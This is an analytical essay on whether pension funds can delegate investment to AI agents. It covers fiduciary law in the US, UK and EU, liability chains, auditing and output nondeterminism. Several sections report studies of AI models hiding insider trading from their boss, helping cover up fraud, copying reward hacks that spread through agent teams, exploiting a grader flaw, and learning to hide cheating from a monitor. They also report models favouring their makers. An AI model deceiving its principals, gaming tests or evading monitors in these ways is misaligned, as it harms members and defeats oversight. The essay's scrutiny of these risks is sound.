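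*The Secret Agenda* (2025) takes this result as direct evidence that an AI system could appear to obey financial regulations while hiding its actions. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that a deceptive report doesn't prove a deceptive aim. A program that flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip, and another to decide whether to admit it, would deceive its boss a quarter of the time without having any aim.

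Shkolnikov then tested whether two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had an aim in concealing the tip, by varying whether the boss already knew about it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the boss didn't know and so could be misled. This is evidence that the models' answers depended partly on whether anybody could be misled, and so weren't purely random. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and nearly vanished for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively. Telling the models to maximise quarterly returns also made both more inclined to conceal, even when concealment would have forfeited the gains, which one wouldn't expect of a model pursuing profit. Shkolnikov treats this last comparison as exploratory.

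A pension fund member suffers the same loss whether an AI manager's dishonesty comes from its prompt or its training, but the source affects how trustees can fix it. Trustees can change the role and instructions in the prompt, though a better prompt may only hide dishonesty that the model learned in training.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven open models, working alone or in teams of three. In the teams, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to the boss. The researchers also varied the pressure on the agents and their instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless.

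| Share of all runs | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the tip and kept hiding it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| The same, under the greatest pressure | 36% | 87% |

Single agents and teams that made the trade both hid the reason about nine times in ten. Teams were more dishonest overall mainly because they made the trade more often. The design may explain part of this. The first agent's job was to pass on public and private signals, so the tip reached the decision-maker through what looked like an ordinary channel. But a pension fund might well divide the work the same way. Most of the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are also well behind the current frontier, and another AI model judged the results.

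Other evidence suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then instructed them to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. None of these studies put people in the same position, so they can't show whether a human manager would have been more honest, though some human managers do trade on tips and lie about it.

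### Cheating that spreads

Agents working in teams can also pick up bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that reliably followed Wang's rule about holding cash. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete.

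When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Honest agents were much better able to stop the cheat from spreading when they warned the others early. When one posted a warning about the faulty test while the cheat was still unlabelled, 20% of the other agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

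Something similar has happened without researchers planting the first cheat. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

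The 44-agent design for asset allocation also has agents that read and vote on each other's work. If one of them justified a high return estimate for private equity by picking a convenient start date, and the memo passed review, the others could take this as the accepted way to justify an estimate. This is a guess, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and nobody has tried the experiment on investment memos. The habit of cheating also faded in some conditions. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents with no exposure to cheating.

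One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, copied none, and reported the faulty test every time. That result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. It also may not apply to other Claude models, since another study that Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A fund can't assume that a model will stay honest after an upgrade, and it should test agents in the team where they will work, not one at a time.

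### The provider's own interests

A fund that uses a commercial model also depends on the company that provides it, whose interests differ from the members'. A provider that charges by use earns more when the agents do more analysis, much as a broker earns more when clients trade more. It also has an interest in its own reputation and share price.

Anthropic's first public offering is a recent example of this conflict. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering on 18 November at $83 a share for 980 million shares, about $81 billion in total. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected the shares to reach index funds and American workplace pension accounts over time. Some of the largest public pension plans already stood to gain from the listing, according to Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. Pension fund staff who use Claude may therefore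 ask it to value Anthropic, its developer.

The closest test of such favouritism concerns news rather than shares. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used a method they had registered in advance to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories, each bad for one of those companies. Their measure is 1 if a company's models are entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to the others, and 0 if they treat all the companies alike.

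| Maker | Favouritism toward its own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be chance, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. The effects are mostly small, and nobody would notice them in a single conversation. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its models this way on purpose, or by accident, for example by using its employees' writing. A model might also have developed the tendency on its own, but the experiment can't distinguish these causes. In all four companies with an effect, the newest model was the least partial. That could be real progress, or the newest models may be better at detecting tests. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models wrote that the user might be testing them.

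Earlier work shows that a model's idea of its own identity can easily produce favouritism. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match pleasant and unpleasant words to the names of rival models. In its ordinary web version, GPT-4o made the match that favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, where it hadn't been told which model it was, this fell to 53%, close to chance. When told that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Similar biases appeared when models judged job candidates and AI technologies. Matching words is very different from valuing a company, and these models are now old, but the result suggests that not telling a model who made it would be a simple precaution.

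There seems to be no published test of whether models overvalue their makers' shares. Researchers could easily run one by giving models from several makers the same accounts and comparing their valuations, but they would need to separate loyalty from other biases. For example, in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put about 32% of its recommended share investments into Apple. Models may also favour the whole AI industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that AI featured in most of the models' lists of investment advice, usually in first place. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, with every other detail unchanged, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%.

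The direct cost to a pension fund is probably modest. If favouritism led a €100 billion fund to hold 2.5% of its assets in its AI provider's shares instead of 2%, and those shares then lagged the rest of the portfolio by 20%, the fund would be €100 million, or 0.1%, worse off. A second opinion from another company's model would help, unless both models are biased towards AI companies in general. Optimism about the whole industry could cost much more, because it would affect far more of the portfolio.

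### Can trustees inspect and retrain an AI's incentives?

Supporters of delegation could reply that an AI system's incentives can at least be repaired. Researchers can, to some extent, inspect a model's internal workings, rerun a decision with one detail changed, and remove a taste for gambling, none of which trustees can do with a human manager. Shkolnikov, for example, could replay the same insider trade with a boss who knew and with one who didn't.

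Retraining can reduce deception in AI models surprisingly well, and by more than a fund could expect from sending dishonest traders on a training course. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. They then used a smaller model, already trained to be honest, to correct the larger models' answers. Persistent deception fell from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams, with little loss of ability on standard tests.

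The remaining 15% would still be intolerable in a manager, and the rate rose to 28% under the greatest pressure. Retraining can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. As in the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, developers who retrain a system against a test for dishonesty may therefore end up with one that is only good at passing the test.

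Inspecting a model's internals also gives only crude information. Vaid looked inside a small open model for a signal that cheating was permitted, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission). Agents that had seen a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that had seen the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, with overlapping margins of error. These scores are a useful hint about what influenced the model, but they are far from a readable list of its aims.

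Most funds couldn't inspect their models even that closely, because they rent them. Barton and colleagues wanted to know whether their trading agents' internal states contained warnings of large losses, but they had no access to the model that had made the trades, so they had to study a much smaller one reading the same information. A fund that rents its model has to ask the provider to inspect and retrain it, and the provider also decides what counts as fixed.

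## Fiduciary law and who answers for losses

A pension fund can lose a lot of money if a provider repairs a faulty model late or not at all. Whether the fund gets any of it back depends on law that developed when every manager was a person or a company. A fiduciary, such as a pension trustee, is legally bound to act with care and loyalty for someone else. Software can't be a fiduciary, so a court has to find a person or company whose duty covered what the software did.

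### Loyalty and prudence

In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most pension plans run by private employers. State law governs public plans, often in similar words. The duty of loyalty in Section 404 of ERISA (govinfo, *§ 1104. Fiduciary duties*) requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries". The duty of prudence requires the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use in the same circumstances. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes both duties as strict standards of conduct that come from the older law of trusts.

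Part of the duty of loyalty is set out in definite rules. Section 406, for example, generally forbids a pension plan from buying property from the employer, which would settle the earlier example of the employer's headquarters. Such rules are easy to give an AI system as hard limits.

The rest of the duty of loyalty is harder to apply to AI. A model has no such duty, so it would not breach one by overvaluing its maker's shares. The investment firm using the model might breach its own duty, but only if the firm knew about the bias or should have looked for it.

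### When a careful decision loses money

Prudence depends on how a fiduciary made a decision, given what they could have known then. Under section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model trust law that most American states have adopted, courts should not judge compliance by hindsight. This makes statistical sense because, if even twenty years of returns can't separate skill from luck, one bad investment is very weak evidence that the decision was careless.

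Suppose two American funds have $1 billion each. The trustees of the first tested an AI system for a year, set limits on it and read its reports. The system compares several forecasts, records its reasons and moves 5% of the fund into long-dated bonds. Interest rates then rise unexpectedly, and the bonds lose 20%, or $10 million. A trustee of the second fund puts 5% into a property company on a friend's recommendation, without reading the accounts, and the investment gains $10 million.

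The first fund's trustees have probably met their duty and owe nothing. The second fund's trustee has breached it, but the fund has no loss to recover. Under section 409 of ERISA, a court could still remove that trustee and make them hand over any personal profit from the deal, though people seldom sue when a fund has made money.

Courts sometimes excuse decisions that look alarming from outside. In one case, the Labor Department objected that a fiduciary named Graham had put 63% of a plan's assets into a single piece of land. The trial court found that Graham had breached neither the duty to diversify nor the duty of loyalty, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision.

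This way of judging decisions could make AI look better than it is, because an agent can produce a thorough record of its reasoning at almost no cost. Some of the KellyBench agents didn't follow their own written strategies, so the record may not describe how an agent actually decided. A court should therefore give more weight to what the trustees did, including whether they tested the system and read what it sent them. Even a thorough memo would be evidence against the trustees if none of them had read it.

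The standard can also change, since it compares a fiduciary with others who know the field. Few people today would call a trustee imprudent for not using AI. But if nearly every fund were using AI to check for errors in 2035, a trustee who refused might have to explain why.

### Whether a trustee may delegate to a machine

For a long time, trustees could hardly delegate investment decisions even to people. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* traces how American law changed. In 1830, a Massachusetts court told trustees to manage money as prudent people manage their own. As late as 1957, the standard summary of trust law said that trustees should not delegate what they could reasonably do themselves. The 1992 version relaxed this rule because portfolios had become too complicated for most trustees to manage alone.

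Under section 402(c)(3) of ERISA, a pension plan's named fiduciary may appoint an "investment manager" with power to buy and sell the plan's assets (*§ 1102. Establishment of plan*, official govinfo copy stamped February 2026). According to a notice from the U.S. Department of Labor, the manager must be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company. It must also have acknowledged in writing that it is a fiduciary (section 3(38), quoted by BenefitsLink). An AI system can't meet these conditions, but ERISA doesn't forbid a company that meets them to use AI for its decisions.

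Under section 405(d), in govinfo's *§ 1105. Liability for breach of co-fiduciary*, trustees who properly appoint an investment manager are not liable for the manager's acts, though they remain liable for their own and for knowingly joining in a breach. Trustees who gave a model direct control of the money would not have appointed an investment manager, so they would not get this protection, and the law would treat the model's trades as their own.

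The protection has limits even when the manager is a company. Section 405(d) mentions only trustees, but at many employers a committee appoints the manager. InvestmentNews' *Appointing and monitoring a 401(k) investment manager under ERISA* raises this problem in discussing Perez v. WPN. The law firm Hodgson Russ describes a suit in which the Labor Department tried to hold a committee and its members liable for a manager's multimillion-dollar losses and for failing to monitor the manager. The committee argued that appointing the manager had relieved it of responsibility for the investments.

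The Uniform Prudent Investor Act leaves more room for argument. Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment to an "agent", meaning here someone who acts on the trustee's behalf. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, in setting the terms and in reviewing the work. Palkowski argues that an AI system can probably fill this role:

1. The Act doesn't define "agent" or require one to be human.
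2. Courts applying section 9 examine how the trustee chose and supervised the agent, and pay little attention to what the agent is.
3. No American statute that Palkowski found expressly bars AI from the role.
4. A trustee who takes care at all three stages can therefore delegate to AI.

The second step is weaker than it looks. The agents in the courts' cases were people and firms, so the courts had no reason to ask whether anything else could be an agent. Under Section 9, an agent also owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the work, submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. Software can't accept work, owe a duty or appear in court. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

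Palkowski's reading would also leave the beneficiaries of a careful trustee with nobody to claim from. A trustee who follows section 9 is not liable for the agent's decisions, and if the agent were software, it could not pay compensation. Palkowski plainly doesn't want this, and ends by describing AI as a tool under the trustee's continuing responsibility. But if AI is only a tool, the trustee hasn't delegated anything and can't use section 9's protection.

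Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, takes a more practical approach, in which the trustee delegates to a person or firm that uses AI, so there is still someone who can be sued. Tracz argues that reasonable care then includes knowing how that person or firm uses AI.

British law is stricter about who can be given power over investment decisions. Section 34 of the Pensions Act 1995 lets trustees delegate these decisions to a fund manager who may lawfully make them under financial services law, which normally means a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority. With a few exceptions, such as a committee of the trustees themselves, they may not delegate the decisions to anyone else. Trustees are not responsible for the manager's mistakes if they took all reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager had suitable knowledge and experience and was working competently.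 Section 33 prevents the trustees and the manager from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability for careless investment.

Under an order from 2001, trustees who make a scheme's day-to-day investment decisions generally count as running a regulated business and so need authorisation. This would generally apply to trustees who tried to get around section 34 by calling an AI system their own tool. In practice, a British scheme that lets AI trade every day therefore needs an authorised firm that answers for the trades.

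The European Union takes a similar position in its directive on workplace pension funds, Directive 2016/2341 (IORP II). Funds must invest in the best long-term interests of their members as a whole. They may outsource the work under a written agreement, but under Article 31 they keep full responsibility for it. The European Commission proposed revising the directive in November 2025.

The EU's AI Act does little to determine who answers for a pension fund's losses. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not investing a pension fund's assets. Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, such as documenting how they built the models, but these don't entitle a pension fund to compensation.

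### What regulators have told trustees

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions in Britain, has published more on this than most of its counterparts. In June 2025 it said that trustees must understand the role of AI in the industry (Duckmanton, *TPR highlights AI benefits, but issues a note of caution too*). Its *AI plan*, published on 20 May 2026, confirms that trustees remain accountable for decisions and outcomes when they delegate. As IPE reported, they can't pass this responsibility to a technology company. The regulator expects trustees to know where their suppliers use AI, to test it before use and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

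Formal guidance with seven principles followed on 29 October. Actuarial Post's *TPR urges schemes to embrace AI opportunities responsibly* reports that the guidance explains how existing duties apply without creating separate rules. The most important principle for delegation is that AI should "support, not replace, trustee judgement" (quoted in Tapper (2026), *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*).

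Taken literally, that principle would rule out an AI system that sets a fund's allocation without the board's approval. Its meaning is less clear for lower-level decisions. Trustees already let fund managers' judgement replace their own on which shares to buy, as section 34 allows, and the guidance doesn't change that law. The most natural reading is that the board must keep the decisions that belong to it.

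Two more guides appeared in November. On the 24th, a working group convened by the regulator launched a practical guide for trustees, which collects information about AI in one place and is meant to be updated (Stapleton, *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees*, 2026). Two days later the Pensions Management Institute, a professional body, published its own guide, which urges "effective governance", according to Professional Pensions' *PMI launches AI guide with TPR and industry firms* (2026). The British government also began consulting on draft guidance about trustees' fiduciary duties. The draft deals with long-term financial risks such as climate change, according to Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation*.

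Many boards fall well short of what the regulator expects. The consultancy Aon surveyed 61 British defined-benefit schemes, and Actuarial Post reports that trustees at 76% of them made some use of AI. But 61% of the schemes didn't know how their advisers used it, and 73% had not specifically assessed how their providers governed it. In Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance*, an Aon partner said no scheme could yet claim to do everything the guidance suggests. A board that never asked whether its fund manager used AI would find it hard to show in court that it had taken all reasonable steps to check the manager's competence.

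American public plans are getting similar advice from their lawyers. In *A Governance Imperative*, Reiser and Dugan argue that a ban on AI would only lead people to use it secretly, and that boards should instead list where it is used and make a named person accountable for each use. Their firm sells advice on such policies, but the argument is sound, since boards can't supervise tools they don't know about.

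### One loss, followed down the chain

The law has strong remedies against people. In the 1980s, a New York court found the trustees of a truck drivers' pension fund jointly liable for its losses, removed them and appointed replacements, as Judge Mansfield recounted when the trustees appealed. A court can't do any of this to an AI system. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay with. A fund can stop using a model, but this has little effect on the model, which other clients still use and which another manager may bring back to the same fund.

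Regulators are clear that somebody is always responsible for a loss, so the common term "accountability gap" can mislead. But the responsible party may be unable to pay, and may not be the one who could have prevented the loss.

Suppose a British defined-benefit scheme with £1 billion hires an authorised investment firm, under a mandate that caps corporate bonds at 20% of the fund. The firm uses an AI agent that runs on a rented model. After the provider updates the model, the agent starts misclassifying some corporate bonds as government bonds, and the fund's holding of corporate bonds reaches 35%. Corporate bonds then fall by 20% while government bonds hold their value. The extra £150 million in corporate bonds costs the scheme £30 million.

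In this example, the firm has £5 million of its own and £10 million of insurance. Its contract with the provider caps any claim at one year's fees, which were £400,000. Such caps are common in software contracts.

| Claim | Basis | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme against firm | Breach of the mandate and lack of care | £15.4 million, after which the firm is insolvent |
| Firm against provider | Contract, up to the cap | £0.4 million, included in the line above |
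| Scheme against provider | No contract between them | Probably nothing |
| Scheme against trustees | Failure to check the firm properly | Nothing if they took reasonable steps |
| Anyone against the AI agent | None, since it isn't a legal person | Nothing |

The scheme has a strong claim against the firm, which broke a clear limit that ordinary software could have enforced. Section 33 prevents the firm from relying on a cap on its liability for carelessness. But the firm can't pay more than it has, so £14.6 million of the loss remains, and the employer has to make that up over time. In a defined-contribution scheme, the members would bear it.

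The provider, whose update set off the error, pays about 1% of the loss. Section 33 doesn't override the cap on its liability, because the trustees never delegated an investment decision to it. An English court could strike down an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, but many contracts with model providers fall under foreign law. The scheme could also sue the provider directly for negligence, but English courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility toward the claimant.

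A claim for a defective product wouldn't recover investment losses either. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, but they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

American law might offer another way to hold the AI provider liable. ERISA treats anyone who exercises discretionary control over a plan's assets as a fiduciary, regardless of their title in the contract. A plan could argue that a provider has such control if its model makes the decisions. The provider would answer that it only supplies software and doesn't know of the plan. The provider's argument seems stronger while the investment firm writes the model's instructions and can overrule its decisions, but it weakens as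 the firm does less.

If the agent had instead stayed within its mandate and lost the same £30 million through a poor forecast, the scheme would normally recover nothing from anybody, just as it would if a human manager had made an honest mistake. Most investment losses are of this kind. The law has never insured pension funds against bad judgement, so using an AI does not weaken the fund's legal position for these losses.

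### Whether insurance and indemnities fill the gap

Defenders of delegating to AI can point out that human managers don't pay for large losses either. A portfolio manager who carelessly loses £30 million can't repay it from a salary, so the fund sues the employer, whose insurer pays. Courts have also held companies, which are not human, liable for centuries. In Actuarial Post's *The Pension Regulator's AI plan*, Chris Varley of the consultancy Hymans Robertson mentions that Air Canada was held liable for a discount its chatbot invented. The Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

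This reply is right about who is liable but less convincing about whether there would be enough money to cover the loss. In the example, another £20 million of insurance would have covered the scheme's whole loss, and trustees could have made that a condition of hiring the firm. But insurers set prices from past claims, and few of those involve AI managers. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI from business policies, so trustees should check the exclusions as well as the amount of cover.

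An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss, is only as reliable as the party that gives it. Many employers indemnify their scheme's trustees, but a defined-benefit employer has to cover the loss anyway, so the indemnity adds nothing to the members' security. An indemnity paid from the scheme's own assets would be worse, since the members' fund would be compensating itself. One from a large model provider would be worth much more, because the provider has money and can prevent some of the errors. A big pension fund could ask for one, but a small scheme has little bargaining power.

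Liability also makes people careful, though the usual arrangements do this less well. The investment firm in the example has a strong reason to test its agent, but it can't see inside the model and may not know when the provider changes it. The provider has both kinds of information but only £400,000 at stake. A higher liability cap or a duty to warn clients before each update would give the provider more reason to take care.

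### What members think

Members can't easily refuse any of this, because most workers join their employer's scheme automatically and never choose who invests the money. Data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions about them as individuals, such as the refusal of an ill-health pension. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises trustees to consider the British data regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions. But these rights hardly apply to a decision to move a fund from shares to bonds, because it isn't about any one member.

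Surveys give a mixed picture of what members want. *How pension members are using AI* (Stapleton, October 2026) reported that members remained sceptical about using AI to inform decisions that affect their retirement. The survey came from Local Pensions Partnership Administration, which administers public-sector pensions, and the law firm Burges Salmon. But almost 40% of British adults had used AI for future financial planning in the past year, according to a Lloyds Banking Group survey cited by the Pensions Regulator. Among those aged 25 to 34, 23% trusted AI's financial advice more than traditional sources.

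These numbers depend heavily on the question asked. Menezes's *AI, advice and accountability* cites another survey, which found that 2.79 million British adults, about 5%, were using AI tools for advice on money, savings or investments. That is roughly an eighth of the Lloyds figure. Somebody who once asked a chatbot what an annuity is might count in the Lloyds survey but not in this one.

All these surveys also concern advice, which a member can ignore. Someone who likes asking a chatbot about pensions might still object if it controlled the fund. Other members might accept AI management despite distrusting chatbots, if it cut fees and a competent board supervised it. A defined-contribution scheme could test whether members would accept AI management by offering it as an option beside its ordinary one, with the differences clearly explained. Members of a defined-benefit scheme share a single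 pool of assets, so they would have to accept whatever the trustees chose.

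## How the delegation would be audited

Members who can't choose their pension fund's manager depend on someone else to check that manager. An announcement that an AI manager "passed its audit" could mean a lot or very little, depending on which questions the auditors asked. Auditors have established methods for answering only some of the questions they could ask about a manager.

### What an auditor can ask

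An auditor can most easily check whether the fund held and earned what it reported. The investment industry has common rules for this, called GIPS. Under the CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Verifiers When Verifying Asset Owners* (2025), in force since January 2026, an outside verifier recalculates a sample of returns and compares holdings with records from independent parties, such as the custodian bank that holds the assets. The verifier can't rely only on asking staff when it could inspect a document or redo a calculation. These checks are the same whether a person or an AI agent chose the investments.

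GIPS verification, however, covers an organisation as a whole. Assurance about a particular fund's return requires a separate "performance examination". Verification also provides little evidence about whether a manager stayed within its risk limits.

Auditors can check hard limits with ordinary software that compares every trade and holding with the mandate. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of check on a month of simulated trading. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often breached the cap on any single asset, usually because of bad arithmetic. The agents considered the cap but made mistakes when combining their existing holdings, new orders and price changes.

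Checking trades one at a time can miss problems that build up slowly. A CFA Institute blog post from March 2026 describes a portfolio whose risk gradually becomes concentrated even though no single trade breaks a limit. To catch this, an auditor has to look at how the portfolio changed over months, how often the system came close to its limits, and when people overruled it.

Auditors would find it harder to judge whether the decision process was sound. American bank supervisors issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. It also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing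 to get them fixed. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The guidance is non-binding and is for banks, not pension funds. More importantly, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank supervisor, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. If a bank used the 44-agent system for asset allocation, the guidance would cover the optimisers that calculate portfolio weights, but not the agent that chooses which return forecast to use.

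Auditors have no established method for finding out whether a system would behave the same way in conditions it hasn't met. They can run some useful tests, but these cover only conditions somebody thought to invent.

### An audit of one decision

Suppose a fund had bought the portfolio that the 44-agent system proposed in March 2026. An auditor wants to examine one forecast behind it, that US growth shares would return 6.2% a year.

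The auditor starts with the archive. Ang and colleagues keep each agent's prompts, instructions and written reasoning, along with the model version and the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The auditor also needs a copy of every web page and data file the agents read, because web pages change and statistical offices revise their figures. If the archive contains only the final memo, most of the following steps are impossible.

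The auditor can next rerun the numerical work and should get identical numbers, because this system does it in ordinary code. The auditor can also partly check the forecast. The agent put 60% of the weight on valuation-based methods, which gave 3.2% and 3.5%, and 5% on a historical method, which gave 13.3%. If the other 35% went to two methods that gave 9.7% and 10.0%, the blend is between 6.0% and 6.3%. The reported 6.2% is therefore consistent with the stated weights, though this doesn't show that the weights were sensible.

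The auditor then sends the agent the same request, say, 30 times. Suppose the forecasts average 6.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The original 6.2% would be a fairly ordinary answer, but so would 7.4%, and the committee should know that. Staff who wanted to buy more shares could exploit this spread by running the agent five times and keeping only the highest forecast, which would typically be about 0.7 points above the average. The archive therefore has to include every run, in a log that staff can't edit.

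The auditor changes the inputs to test whether the stated reason drove the forecast. The agent said it had lowered its forecast for growth shares because they were expensive, at about 31 times their average earnings over the past ten years. The auditor changes that multiple to 15, recalculates the valuation-based forecasts in code, and runs the agent another 30 times. If high prices were the reason, the agent should now put much less than 60% of the weight on valuation.

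The auditor should also change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the methods appear. With 30 runs of each version and the spread above, a shift of about 0.3 points would be enough to suggest that the order mattered. *Keeping control when tools can act* (2026), by the asset manager Robeco, recommends similar checks with different time periods, cost assumptions and wording. It warns that an answer may be too fragile to rely on if a small change reverses it.

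The March run already contains a rough version of the valuation test. The agents cut the mechanical blend's forecast by only 0.2 points for emerging markets, priced at 13 times earnings, but by 1.1 points for large American companies, at 25 times earnings, and by 2.0 points for growth shares. This pattern fits the stated reason, but Ang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might just be pessimistic, and that separating the two explanations would require a period when shares were cheap, which the models would partly remember. Invented prices avoid this problem, though an unrealistic combination of figures might confuse the agent.

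The auditor could also test the whole system with invented crises, whose outcomes can't be in a model's training data. One might simulate a month in which shares fall by 45%, inflation reaches 9%, a data supplier goes offline and the employer misses its contribution. There is no correct return to compare with the result, but the auditor can see whether the system kept to its hard limits, asked for help, or sold shares at the bottom. The main weakness is that a model may recognise the scenario as fiction and behave differently.

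Finally, an independent firm values the holdings without seeing the system's own figures. This is simple for the 18 listed asset classes in the March portfolio, which have market prices. Independent valuation matters much more for private assets, because an AI system that helps value its own investments also influences its own score.

Auditors couldn't test the forecast by waiting to see whether it comes true, because the three years of returns it covers are far too few.

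### Why the same request can give different answers

The auditor has to run the agent 30 times because language models often give different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even at the setting where the model always picks the most likely next word. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

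The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A provider's server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. Occasionally, such a small difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and that word affects everything it writes afterwards. A pension fund's forecast could therefore depend slightly on how many other customers were using the service at that moment.

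Engineers can fix this by making the calculations independent of batch size. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. That delay would hardly matter to a fund that sets its allocation twice a year, but the fund would need to run the model itself or find a provider that offers the fix.

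*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on financial tasks such as answering questions about company filings. Two small models gave identical answers every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, conclude that small models suit regulated work better. But they tested only one model that large, with 16 runs per condition, which is thin evidence for a general rule about size. The Thinking Machines result also shows that an even larger model can be perfectly consistent. Consistency makes a small model easy to audit, but the model may still repeat the same mistake every time.

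How much the variation matters depends on the task. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that, with fixed settings, more than 98% of tokens come out the same. Even at 98%, 20 tokens in a 1,000-token memo would differ, and these could include the forecast.

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given identical market data produced completely different sequences of trades from one run to the next. The models also tended to buy straight after selling, or sell straight after buying, and telling them to hold for a minimum period didn't fully stop this.

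*EvolveTrade* (2026) reports less variation between runs. A basic trading agent using GPT-5-mini returned 1.9% in January 2025 and 4.2% in September, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.52 points across three runs. Three runs is a very small sample, and runs can earn similar returns from quite different trades, so these results don't necessarily conflict with findings of greater variation.

Zhang and colleagues address this by having the model write a strategy as code, which then makes every trade. The model may write different code each time, but the fund can choose one version, which an auditor can rerun exactly. This works well for rules about when to buy and sell, but less well for the 6.2% forecast, because there the fund uses an agent to make judgements that nobody has managed to write as rules.

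The same prompt can give a materially different answer after a provider updates its model. Ang and colleagues therefore keep one version throughout each review cycle, and they recommend regularly retesting the agents on a fixed set of tasks. With the version fixed, an auditor who gets a different answer knows that an update didn't cause it. Fixing the version doesn't solve the rounding problem, however, and the provider can still retire the model.

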